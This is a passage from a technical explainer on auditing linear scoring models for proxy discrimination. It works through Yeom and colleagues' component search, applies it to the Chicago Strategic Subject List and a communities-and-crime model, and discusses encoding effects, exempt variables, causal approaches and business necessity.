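At a threshold of 0.36, the most influential component is the whole score. At 0.60, it is X₁ + 2X₂ plus about 41% of X₃. The unrelated contribution X₃ lowers the association but adds variance, so the search includes as much of it as the threshold allows. At 0.69, the component can include almost none of X₃. At 0.80, the search also has to reduce 2X₂, and the most influential component is X₁ plus five-sixths of 2X₂. At 1.00, only multiples of Z remain, and the largest is 2Z. With s = −1, the search finds nothing at any threshold, because no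 component of this score is negatively correlated with Z.

The row for 0.80 shows how the approximate search can fail. The search returns a component made up of X₁, about 77% of 2X₂ and about 19% of X₃. If δ is 0.25, this component is a proxy. If δ is 0.34, it is not a proxy, although another component is. If δ is 0.5, the model contains no proxy, but the search still gives a false alarm because its bound is 1.61. The approximate search could not rule out a proxy in this model at ε = 0.80 for any permitted δ, since δ is at most 1.

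### A second bound

The overestimate grows with the number of contributions that point in different directions. In the earlier example with 20 weak features, the whole score has an influence of 1, but the sum of the lengths gives a bound of 10.3. Yeom and colleagues note that the overestimate has no general limit.

The auditor can often do better by giving the same software a different objective. A component's association multiplied by its influence equals Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(Z) × Var(Ŷ)). Every component in the cone has an association of at least ε, so

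Infl(P) ≤ Cov(P, Z)² / (ε × Var(Z) × Var(Ŷ))

Covariance with Z is linear in the α values, so standard software can find its maximum over the cone for s = 1 and its minimum for s = −1. If the resulting component has an association of exactly ε, its influence equals the bound, and the auditor has solved the exact problem.

This happens in the three-feature example at ε = 0.80, where the search returns X₁ plus five-sixths of 2X₂. For the 20 weak features at ε = 0.5, the covariance bound is 1.03, compared with 10.3 for the sum of the lengths.

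The covariance bound is sometimes higher than the sum of the lengths. If a model has a single feature whose association is far above ε, the sum is exact and the covariance bound is too high. Both bounds are valid, so the auditor can use the smaller one. The quick check in the feature-by-feature audit, which added up the positive and negative gaps separately, is the covariance bound without the cone.

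### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Yeom and colleagues tried their algorithm on two policing datasets. One came from the Strategic Subject List, with which the Chicago Police Department rated people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. The scores ran from 0 to 500. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the page that accompanies the published data, the model did not use race or sex. Its eight inputs were:

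- age at the latest arrest
- number of times the person had been a shooting victim
- number of times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

The published data covered 398,684 people, with one row for each. Yeom and colleagues kept only people whose recorded race was Black or white and whose recorded gender was male or female, and they dropped rows with missing data. This left 290,085 people, so the results leave out more than a quarter of the list. Because they did not have the police department's formula, they trained a linear model to predict the published scores from the same eight inputs. Their model explained about 80% of the variance in the scores.

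The table gives their results for race with s = 1. With s = −1, no component was associated strongly enough with race. The last column uses δ = 0.05.

| ε | Exact search | Approximate search: upper bound | Approximate search: actual influence | Proxy use at δ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8816 | 1.6933 | 0.8476 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.2263 | 0.6683 | 0.1874 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.1090 | 0.3820 | 0.0987 | Yes |
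| 0.04 | 0.0427 (stopped early) | 0.1432 | 0.0420 | Undecided |
| 0.05 | 0.0065 (stopped early) | 0.0270 | 0.0080 | No |
| 0.06 | 0.0028 | 0.0085 | 0.0027 | No |
| 0.07 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | No |

Each search took less than a second. The proxies for gender were somewhat weaker than those for race. Yeom and colleagues had expected weak proxies, because the model's creator had said that it avoided variables that could lead to discrimination. When they exempted gang membership, the input most closely associated with race, they found no component with an association of 0.033 or more.

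In two rows, the exact search stopped early because the solver's equations at each step no longer had a unique solution. The researchers used the Python package CVXOPT. Its manual, *Nonlinear Convex Optimization*, explains that when a solver stops for numerical reasons, it returns the last values it reached. These may not be close to the maximum. At ε = 0.05, the exact search returned an influence of 0.0065, although the approximate search had found a component with 0.0080.

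The other figures in that column also need caution, because the manual describes solvers for convex problems and the exact problem isn't convex. A solver could therefore return a component as optimal when it is only the best one nearby. The safest reading is that the greatest influence at each threshold lies between the influence of the best component either search found and the upper bound.

That range is enough to decide every row except ε = 0.04. At ε = 0.05, the bound of 0.0270 is below δ, so the substitute model has no proxy use even though the exact search failed. At 0.03, both searches found components with an influence of about 0.1, so it does have proxy use. At 0.04, the greatest influence could be anywhere from 0.0427 to 0.1432, a range that includes δ. A branch-and-bound search or the covariance bound might settle it.

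The whole score has an influence of 1, so if the 0.8816 in the first row really is the maximum at ε = 0.01, the whole score's association with race is below 0.01, and a test of the model's output would have found very little.

### The part of the score that the substitute missed

The results apply to the substitute model, not directly to the police department's own. A least-squares fit leaves part of the real score unexplained, and the component search does not examine that part, which is uncorrelated with the substitute's score. If it makes up 20% of the real score's variance, it would count as having an influence of 0.2 on that score, four times a δ of 0.05.

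An auditor in this position can at least subtract the substitute's score from each person's published score and calculate the association between the differences and race. Yeom and colleagues do not report this figure. A high association would reveal a problem, but a low one would not rule out a proxy, because the differences may contain parts whose associations with race cancel out.

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) also trained substitutes for the Chicago scores. They first tested their method on a known linear model for predicting weapon possession during police stops in New York. The model gave three features weights of 3, 1 and 1. Their substitute recovered those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. So auditing a substitute is as good as auditing the original when the original is linear and the auditor has all its inputs.

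Tan and colleagues gave their substitute for the Chicago model all 16 features in the published data, including race and sex. The substitute relied only on the eight that the police said they used. This supports the claim that the Chicago model did not use race directly, but it does not rule out proxy use through those eight features.

A linear substitute had a typical error of 17.4 points, compared with 14.0 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent more complicated rules. The random forest's average squared error was about a third lower. Allowing each feature to have a curved effect reduced the error only to 17.2, so the improvement probably came mostly from combinations of features. (Tan and colleagues rescaled the scores before training, so these errors are not directly comparable with the 80% figure.)

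The researchers also tested whether the published data lacked an important input. If the original model used a missing feature that helps predict shootings, the linear substitute should make its largest errors for the same people as a model trained to predict shootings from the published data. They found almost no such relationship for Chicago. The substitute therefore probably failed to reproduce part of the score because the original model wasn't linear, not because the data lacked an input.

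For COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, the same test suggested that inputs were missing. Not even the flexible substitutes imitated COMPAS well, so searching the components of a linear substitute would be much less informative there.

### What became of the list

The police department shut down the programme on November 1, 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) judged the scores unreliable. The department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, and some records contained errors, such as criminal activity dated after a person's death. The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. The final version, which replaced the list in January 2019, no longer used gang affiliation or narcotics arrests.

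The report also found that officers misunderstood what the scores meant. In the data, 16.3% of the people on the list were identified as confirmed gang members, but one district commander said about 95% were gang members or associates.

The component search compared Black and white people who were already on the list, so it could not detect a disparity in who got onto it. Everyone who had been arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the offence was minor and non-violent, while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not. The Inspector General observed that the list's demographic makeup reflected that of arrests in Chicago, and the ACLU of Illinois said the databases disproportionately contained people of color.

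### Predicting violent crime in 1,994 communities

For the other experiment, Yeom and colleagues built a model they expected to contain strong proxies. They used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), which combines data from the 1990 US census, a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. Each of its 1,994 rows describes a community, not a person. The dataset leaves out some cities, many of them in the Midwest, because disagreements over how to count rapes made their crime figures unreliable.

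The researchers removed the inputs that directly measured race and those with missing values, leaving 90 of the original 122. They trained a linear model to predict each community's rate of violent crime. Their protected attribute was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents, so a proxy in this model indicates a community's racial makeup.

| Quantity | Association with race | Influence |
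|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate of violent crime | 0.48 | – |
| Model's prediction | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Most strongly associated single input | 0.73 | not reported |
| Component made from 58 inputs | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Another component | 0.40 | 14.5 |

Yeom and colleagues describe the increase from 0.48 to 0.65 as the model amplifying bias. Part of the increase could arise simply because predictions from a least-squares model omit whatever the inputs cannot explain, and so vary less than the outcomes. Removing variation unrelated to race raises the association even if the predictions differ no more between communities than the recorded crime rates do. Given the two figures, the covariance with race grew only if the model explained more than 74% of the variance in crime rates.

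The whole score is far above both recommended thresholds, so an auditor could find proxy use here without a search. The search does show how strong the proxies are. The component made from 58 inputs accounts for about a third of the score's variance, and its association of 0.85 is far above the roughly 0.045 expected by chance with 90 inputs.

The component with an influence of 14.5 is harder to interpret. Its covariance with race is about three times that of the whole score, so other contributions must offset much of it. The dataset has many overlapping inputs, including eight measures of recent immigration, and contributions from such inputs can largely cancel each other out.

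### Choosing the thresholds

A peer reviewer complained that the original draft by Yeom and colleagues gave no guidance on choosing ε. They later gave a limit of about 0.05. To see what that limit means in practice, suppose a lender scores applicants from two groups of equal size and rejects the 20% of all applicants with the highest scores. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed within each group, with the same spread.

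The recommended thresholds can flag a component with a small effect. A component whose association and influence are both exactly 0.05 moves the group averages apart by a tenth of the score's standard deviation. If the rest of the score does not differ between the groups, the lender rejects about 21% of one group and 19% of the other.

Much higher thresholds would allow large disparities. With ε at 0.25, a model could pass even if its whole score had an association of 0.24, provided no other component had a higher association. The lender would then reject about 34% of one group and 6% of the other.

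Even with the recommended thresholds, a model can pass with a larger disparity than the smallest one they flag. If the whole score has an association of 0.04 and no component reaches 0.05, the model passes, but the lender rejects about 26% of one group and 14% of the other. Those figures would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the lower rate of favourable outcomes should be at least four-fifths of the higher one. Here the acceptance rates are 74% and 86%, which gives a ratio of 0.86.

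The reviewer also asked whether practitioners should use one value of ε or several, and whether several might produce conflicting results. Searching at several values takes little computation, and the results cannot conflict if the solver finds the true maximum each time. Raising ε only removes components from the search, so the greatest influence can only fall or stay the same. If it rises, the solver missed a more influential component at the lower ε.

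A table of the greatest influence at each ε also shows more than a single verdict. The Chicago substitute and the crime model could both fail an audit with ε at 0.03 and δ at 0.05. But the influence of the strongest component in the Chicago substitute falls below 0.01 by ε = 0.06, while the crime model still has a component with an influence of 0.34 at ε = 0.85.

The auditor should still choose one pair of thresholds for the official verdict before running the search. In the Chicago case, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 changes the verdict from proxy use to no proxy use, so someone who had already seen the table could pick the threshold that gives the verdict they want.

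## How feature encoding and cancellation change the verdict

The component search examines a model's formula, which can be written in different ways without changing anyone's score. An auditor therefore needs to know when the verdict depends on how the formula is written, and when a formula that passes can still lead to unequal decisions.

### Identical scores, different components

The earlier model with three features was Ŷ = X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃, where X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = Z − U and X₃ = W. Suppose a developer replaces X₁ and X₂ with half their sum, A = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and half their difference, B = (X₁ − X₂)/2. No information is lost, because X₁ = A + B and X₂ = A − B. Substituting these into the score gives

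Ŷ = 3A − B + X₃

Everyone's score stays the same. But A equals Z, so the contribution 3A is a perfect proxy with an influence of 9/25 = 0.36. With the original features, the largest perfect proxy was 2Z, whose influence was 0.16.

Another developer combines X₁ and X₂ into a single feature, X₁ + 2X₂. The search can no longer include different shares of X₁ and X₂, so the highest association of any component falls from 1.00 to 0.69. The table shows the greatest influence of any component that reaches each association threshold.

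| ε | Original features | Half-sum and half-difference | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.45 | none |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 | none |

With ε at 0.8 and δ at 0.4, only the second version has proxy use. At the recommended thresholds of 0.05, all three do. The whole score is a component under every encoding, so re-encoding the features cannot remove proxy use from a model whose whole score has an association of at least ε. Encoding matters most when other contributions dilute or cancel the group information. In the extreme case, Z cancels completely, as it does in the score X₁ − X₂. A developer who supplied that difference as one feature would reduce the highest association from 0.5 to 0.

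A test of the scores alone would treat all these versions alike, but the impossibility theorem implies that it could not detect masked proxies. The best way to deal with encoding is to audit the whole pipeline, from the raw data to the score. If the lender collects X₁ and X₂ and merges them itself, the auditor can undo the merge and test the two contributions separately. If the lender calculates the average A, the auditor should test that too, because it is an intermediate value in the pipeline.

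This doesn't help when a lender buys a finished credit score and cannot see its inputs. Raw data also has an encoding, which the designer of the application form chose. The auditor should therefore record where the audit started and say whether another reasonable encoding would change the verdict.

### Categories

A linear model cannot multiply a postcode by a weight, so developers usually create a separate feature for each postcode, which is 1 for people who live there and 0 for everyone else. Testing these features separately can produce a false alarm. In a completely segregated city with four equally large postcodes, the bank lends to everyone from w₁, a white postcode, and b₁, a Black one. Its linear score is the sum of the features for those two postcodes. The sum is unrelated to race, but the contribution for b₁ alone has an association of 0.33 and an influence of 0.75.

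The auditor can avoid this by giving all the features that represent one category the same α. The bank's two postcode features then form a single contribution that has no association with race. If the weights on postcodes followed race, the combined contribution would still be associated with it. Sharing α also means that it doesn't matter which category the developer left out as the baseline, because that choice changes the combined contribution only by a constant.

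Feature-by-feature explanations have similar problems. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and changed only how they represented its inputs when calculating SHAP values. For one person in US census data, grouping ages into 12 ranges reduced the SHAP value for age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. Merging white people with Black or Asian people in one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. An auditor of a linear model can prevent this manipulation by using the exact values that the model multiplies by its weights.

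### Masking a bias or correcting one

In the cancelling example, X₁ = Z + U₁ and X₂ = Z + U₂, so the score X₁ − X₂ contains no group information. Two invented stories fit these equations.

The first is a linear version of the masked-use tree. A lender adds points for X₁, an index of the applicant's neighbourhood that is higher for group B but does not predict repayment. To equalise the group averages, the lender subtracts X₂, an index of how little interest the applicant has shown in borrowing, which is also higher for group B. The deductions therefore go mostly to people who are unlikely to take out a loan. Among applicants with the same level of interest, group B's average score is two points higher.

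In the second story, a court wants to estimate offending, U₁, from recorded arrests, X₁. Police patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily, so its members have more arrests for the same conduct. X₂ measures how heavily police patrol each person's neighbourhood, with some error, U₂. Subtracting X₂ removes the bias from the arrest records. Among people with the same value of X₂, group B's average score is again two points higher, but the difference comes from errors in measuring the patrols. Nobody can tell from the model and its inputs alone which story is true.

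*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) describes a real correction of this type. It estimates the number of offences by dividing the number of arrests by the share of offences that lead to an arrest, which it derives from national surveys. If a group has 30 arrests and one offence in ten leads to an arrest, the estimate is 300 offences. Taking logarithms turns this division into a subtraction with the same form as X₁ − X₂.

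A training algorithm can also find such a correction without anyone intending it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses features that are unrelated to the outcome but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In the court example, the level of patrolling is unrelated to offending, but a model trained on true offending would give it a negative weight.

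### Evidence that separates the two stories

The most useful evidence is an outcome measured independently of the suspected bias, such as a survey of offending. In the court example, members of group B have committed fewer offences on average than other people with the same number of arrests. Once the court subtracts X₂, people with the same score have committed the same number of offences on average, regardless of group.

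A real correction should also improve predictions when the model applies it in the right amount. If Z, U₁ and U₂ all have a variance of 1, arrests alone explain 50% of the variance in offending, and arrests minus half of X₂ explain 67%. Subtracting all of X₂ lowers the figure to 50% again, because it adds all the error in X₂. A model trained only for accuracy would therefore keep some of the group difference. Exact cancellation may mean that somebody was aiming for equal group averages, unless X₂ measures the bias almost perfectly. In the lender's case, neither feature predicts repayment, so the lender could drop both without losing accuracy.

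The auditor also needs evidence that the bias exists and runs in the direction being corrected for. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds a gap of 12.42% to 19.01% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar Black and white people in the COMPAS data, and describes biased arrests as a likely but unproven cause. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that white offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for assault and robbery. For those crimes, correcting for excessive arrests of Black offenders would make the estimates worse.

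*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined predictions of colorectal cancer for 77,836 adults. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but did not predict it among Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less reliably recorded. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race, and allowing the weight on family history to differ by race, made the predictions more accurate for both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

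By contrast, a common formula for kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. A developer who calls an adjustment a correction should therefore be able to show that it makes predictions more accurate within each group.

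### Near-duplicate features

Contributions can also cancel for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. Suppose a lender has two almost identical records of each applicant's income, X₁ and X₁′, and uses the score 10X₁ − 9X₁′. The score is nearly equal to X₁, but the component 10X₁ has about 100 times the score's variance, so the component's influence is close to 100.

Using two income records instead of one can change the verdict. Suppose income has an association of 0.1 with the group, and the model also includes an unrelated feature, W, with 99 times the variance of income. If the model uses one income record with a weight of 1, income has an influence of only 0.01. No component reaches both thresholds of 0.05, so the model passes. If the model instead uses both records, with weights of 10 and −9, applicants' scores barely change, but the component 10X₁ has an influence of about 1,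 so the model fails.

The large weights can still cause harm. If an applicant's second record is one unit too low, their score rises by nine points. If such errors are more common in one group, the model could turn a small difference in record-keeping into a large penalty.

Near-duplicate inputs help explain the component with an influence of 14.5 that Yeom and colleagues found in their violent-crime model. The whole score varies much less than this component, so the component and the rest of the score must have a correlation of about −0.96 or closer to −1. The figure of 14.5 therefore mostly shows that overlapping inputs have offsetting weights. It does not mean that racial information changes the predictions 14.5 times as much as the whole model does.

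### What regularisation changes

Regularisation means penalising large weights when fitting a model. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that ordinary least squares can, by chance, give highly correlated features needlessly large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. For the two income records, weights of 10 and −9 give nearly the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but their squares sum to 181 rather than 0.5, so ridge regression favours the equal weights. With these weights, each record in the model that uses only income has an influence of about 0.25, and no component has an influence much above 1.

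The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead. It typically keeps only one feature from a correlated group (*lassopack*, 2019). Its choice between two near-duplicates can be arbitrary, so the list of features responsible for a proxy may change when the developer refits the model. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) combines the lasso and ridge penalties so that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together.

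Regularisation makes the units of measurement matter during training. Converting income from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't change a finished model's predictions if the income weight is multiplied by 1,000. But ridge regression penalises the larger weight more heavily, so training on the converted feature can produce a different model. Developers usually avoid this by standardising the features first.

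An auditor who can't ask for a new model can treat near-duplicate features as one contribution. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) suggests this for strongly correlated features. The combined contribution 10X₁ − 9X₁′ then has an influence of 1 in the income-only model. The auditor should choose the groups before the search and combine only features that record the same fact. Combining all correlated features would hide real cancellation, since X₁ and X₂ in the court and lender stories also have a correlation of 0.5.

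### When groups differ in spread

As an earlier example showed, squared correlation misses groups that have the same average score but different spreads. The resulting disparity depends on the cut-off. Suppose a score, X, takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and Z is 1 for people whose X is −2 or 2 and 0 for everyone else. A cut-off at 1.5 selects half of the group with Z = 1 and nobody from the other group, while a cut-off at 0 selects half of each.

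Even tiny differences in scores can greatly affect who is selected. In an example from Yeom and Tschantz, half the people in each of two groups have the outcome that a model predicts. Everyone in the first group receives a predicted probability of 0.5. Suppose about 98% of the second group receive 0.51 and the rest receive 0. Both groups average 0.5, and the probabilities are accurate, but a cut-off at 0.505 selects about 98% of the second group and nobody from the first.

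A simple additional check is to calculate the association between Z and each contribution's squared distance from its mean. This detects differences in spread between groups and gives an association of 1 in the example with four values. Normalised mutual information, the measure used for programs, also detects the relationship, with a value of 0.5.

For the whole score, the auditor can compare the groups' full distributions. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes plotting, for each group, the proportion of people at or below every possible score, and measuring the area between the two curves. The area is zero only if the groups have equal selection rates at every cut-off. Checking every cut-off matters when the cut-off can change, as it does in college admissions when the number of places varies from year to year.

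### Logistic regression and decisions made by cut-off

Logistic regression calculates a linear score, s, and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The probability always rises with the score, so a cut-off on the probability is equivalent to a cut-off on the score. The auditor can therefore search the components of s as before, but the variance of s does not show how many decisions a component changes.

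The invented lender's score, 2X₁ + 3X₂, can be 0, 3, 4 or 7, and each value is equally common. The postcode contribution always has an association and an influence of 0.36, but its effect on decisions depends on the cut-off. The last column shows how often a decision changes when one randomly chosen applicant's postcode replaces another's.

| Lender rejects scores above | Group A rejected | Group B rejected | Decisions that change |
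|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 90% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 25% |

With a cut-off of 3.5, the lender rejects everyone who missed two payments and nobody else, so the postcode has no effect on who gets a loan. The postcode would matter again if the lender moved the cut-off or used the score to set interest rates.

For decisions made by cut-off, the auditor should therefore also measure the groups' selection rates, at the current cut-off and at others the lender might plausibly use, and the proportion of decisions that change when a component is swapped between people. The second measurement is the influence measure for programs, which Datta and colleagues apply to logistic regression by treating it as a linear score followed by a yes-or-no test. It is easy to estimate by simulation. By the sample-size formula they use, about 18,400 random pairs of people are enough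 to estimate the proportion to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

The component search can help choose which components to test in this way, but its guarantee no longer holds. It searches for components with high variance, so it can miss one that varies little but changes many decisions because most people's scores are close to the cut-off.

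## Deciding which proxies are justified

A search can show that part of a score is a proxy for race and affects the result, but not whether the model should use that part. For example, a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test may contain a strong proxy for race, and few people would want to remove it.

Datta and colleagues distinguish proxy use, which software can detect, from proxy discrimination, which also depends on human judgment. They represent that judgment by a "normative judgment oracle", O, which stands for human experts whose answers they take as given. For an instance of proxy use, w, O(w) is true if the use is appropriate and false if it is not. A program has proxy discrimination if it contains at least one w for which O(w) is false.

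They mention two reasons for accepting a proxy. One is business necessity, and the other is that people choose the trait. Their example of a chosen trait is hairstyle, which US law has not treated as a proxy for race, even when the two are closely correlated. But the answers can change. California banned discrimination against hairstyles associated with race in 2019, and many other states have done so since.

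With a decision tree, the experts can consider each flagged question separately. This doesn't work for a linear model, because it has infinitely many components, and a small change in the α values usually turns one proxy into another. It is more practical to ask the experts which features the model may use, and then work out which proxies that decision covers.

### Exempting a feature

Yeom and colleagues let the auditor name one exempt variable, a feature whose use is considered justified even though it is associated with the protected attribute. In their example, using the number of prior convictions in a policing model might be acceptable even if one racial group has more convictions on average. They suggest that a feature may qualify for exemption if it directly causes the outcome.

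The exemption should cover only the proxies that exist because of the exempt variable. If the model uses no other feature, it should cover every proxy, and if the variable has a weight of zero, it should cover none. For models in between, let X₁ be the exempt variable and P∖X₁ the component P without X₁'s contribution. Yeom and colleagues excuse a proxy P if it meets both of these conditions:

1. P∖X₁ is not a proxy, because its association is below ε or its influence is below δ.
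2. Asc(P, Z) < Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′, where ε′ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses.

Suppose somebody decides that the invented lender may use postcode. Without postcode, only missed payments remain, which have no association with the group. No component has a higher association with the group than postcode, at 0.36. Every proxy is therefore exempt and the model passes, although group B's average score is still 1.8 points higher than group A's.

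The second condition deals with features that strengthen the exempt variable's association with the protected attribute. In the three-feature example, X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = Z − U and the score is X₁ + 2X₂ + X₃. Suppose X₁ is exempt, ε is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.1. Adding half of the 2X₂ term to X₁ gives 2Z, a perfect proxy. Without X₁, that component is Z − U, whose association of 0.20 is too low for a proxy, so the first condition alone would excuse it. But X₁ also has an association of 0.20, which sets the limit at 0.30, and 2Z exceeds that limit with an association of 1.00. The exemption for X₁ therefore does not justify combining it with X₂ to make a perfect proxy.

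To check a whole model, the auditor runs two versions of the component search:

- The first version fixes α₁ at 0 and looks for proxies among the remaining features.
- The second includes X₁ again but raises the association threshold to Asc(X₁, Z) + ε′, if that is higher than ε.

If either version finds a component with an influence of at least δ, the model contains a proxy that the exemption does not cover. In the three-feature example, the first version finds nothing, because no combination of X₂ and X₃ has an association above 0.20, but the second finds a component with an influence of 0.72.

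The tolerance should be small compared with ε. If ε is 0.05 and the exempt variable has an association of 0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 would let other features almost triple that association.

These conditions do not limit the weight on the exempt variable. If the lender raised the weight on postcode from 3 to 30, the gap between the groups would grow from 1.8 to 18 points, but the exemption would still excuse every proxy. Whoever approves a feature should therefore also ask how large its weight needs to be.

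### Exemptions in the two policing models

In their substitute for the Chicago model, Yeom and colleagues exempted gang membership, partly because they considered it a plausible cause of involvement in violent crime. Every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. The original search was inconclusive with ε at 0.04 and δ at 0.05, but with the exemption, the model has no unexcused proxy at those thresholds. With ε at 0.03, an unexcused proxy might remain.

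In the violent-crime model, exempting any one input made little difference because closely related inputs still formed proxies that were nearly as strong. The same happens in the earlier example with 20 weak features. All 20 together have an association of 0.51 with the group, and if one is exempted, the sum of the other 19 still has an association of 0.50 and an influence of 0.93.

Yeom and colleagues leave exemptions for several variables to future work. The first condition is easy to extend, since the auditor can set the α of every exempt variable to 0. The second is harder, because it compares a component's association with that of the exempt variable. If 10 of the 20 weak features were exempt, each would have an association of 0.05, but their sum would have an association of 0.34. The right comparison depends on whether the experts approved the features only individually or also in combination.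 Exempting more variables might not help the violent-crime model, because Yeom and colleagues looked briefly at the inputs that formed its proxies and doubted that their correlation with race was justifiable.

### When the exempt variable records past discrimination

The Chicago result depends on whether exempting gang membership was justified. The gang membership data came from police records, and Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Lum and Isaac's warning that such records are likely to over-represent the groups and neighbourhoods police focus on. A model trained on them may amplify this bias.

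A biased feature can still predict the outcome accurately if the outcome has the same bias. If the police watch one neighbourhood closely, its residents will have more past arrests and more future ones, so past arrests will predict future arrests well. That accuracy doesn't show that past arrests are a fair measure of offending.

The choice of outcome can also be discriminatory. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often, even if they do other parts of the job better. Distance from work causes lateness, so it would seem to qualify for an exemption. The experts therefore need to approve the outcome before they approve any feature that predicts it.

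For the invented lender, postcode predicts the loan officers' old ratings because the officers added five points for members of group B. To justify using it, the lender would have to show that postcode helps predict something the officers' bias did not affect, such as whether borrowers repaid. But repayment records cover only the applicants the officers accepted.

It also helps to ask whether the organisation can do without the feature. The Chicago police dropped gang affiliation from the final version of their model, so it would be hard to argue that they needed it.

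### Causal accounts of justification

Yeom and colleagues compare their exempt variable with the resolving variables Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. The auditor draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and follows the arrows from the protected attribute to the model's output. Any chain of arrows between them that does not pass through a resolving variable counts as unresolved discrimination.

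This approach covers only causal relationships, while Yeom and colleagues treat any association with the protected attribute as suspect. Suppose people in the lender's town inherit both their group and their address from their parents. Group membership then does not cause anyone's address, so no causal chain leads from the group to the score. Postcode therefore needs no justification under the causal approach, but the component search still flags it.

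The causal approach can also miss a case that the second exemption condition catches. In an earlier example, X₁ = Z + U and X₂ = −U, so the score X₁ + X₂ equals Z. The only causal chain from Z to the score passes through X₁, so if X₁ is a resolving variable, there is no unresolved discrimination. But X₁ has an association of only 0.04 with Z, while the score has an association of 1, so exempting X₁ would not excuse the score at any reasonable tolerance.

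Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a broader causal model. They divide the difference between groups into three effects:

- The direct effect does not pass through any other recorded variable.
- The indirect effect passes through variables that the protected attribute may influence, such as education.
- The spurious effect comes from variables that are related to the protected attribute but not caused by it. Plecko and Bareinboim give ZIP code as an example, so their account would cover an inherited address.

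Society then decides which of these effects business necessity covers. Each covered effect on the score must equal the effect on the real outcome, and the rest must be zero. This would limit the weight the lender's model puts on postcode in a way that the exemption conditions do not.

Plecko and Bareinboim also show how turning scores into decisions can widen a gap between groups. In their example, a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model that knows only each applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

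The change caused by the cut-off is called the margin complement. It is −0.49 for each woman and +0.49 for each man, which accounts for the other 98 points of the gap. Under weak business necessity, a company may reproduce the original 2-point gap, but the cut-off may not add to it. Strong business necessity places no limit on the cut-off's effect. Anyone who approves a feature for use in a score should therefore say whether the approval also covers decisions based on a cut-off.

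In another example, Plecko and Bareinboim apply their method to the COMPAS reoffending score. They imagine a court that accepts the indirect and spurious effects but not the direct one. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on actual reoffending but did have one on the score, so the score would fail the court's test. An effect that passes through inputs missing from the public data also looks direct, so this result does not prove that COMPAS uses race as an input.

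These causal methods can be used to answer questions that correlations can't, but they require a causal diagram that cannot be confirmed from the data alone. Plecko and Bareinboim acknowledge this as a possible limitation. The component search needs no diagram, which makes it easier to run but leaves more for the experts to decide.

### Business need and better alternatives

The legal idea of business necessity involves comparing a model with its alternatives. Until 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B, the main US rule on credit discrimination, said that a neutral lending practice could be lawful despite a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The practice had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect.

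In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan applies this test to a hypothetical bank that predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint bank accounts they have. Both are proxies for divorce, and US law bars lenders from discriminating by marital status. A statistician then discovers that military service predicts defaults equally well and is unrelated to marital status. If a model that uses military service instead would approve even one more divorced applicant, it is the less discriminatory alternative, and the bank can no longer justify the old model.

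Fagan's general rule is that a model should not contain proxies if removing them does not reduce its accuracy. If removing them does reduce accuracy, Fagan mostly leaves the trade-off to lawmakers but suggests that they could limit the total strength of the proxies in a model.

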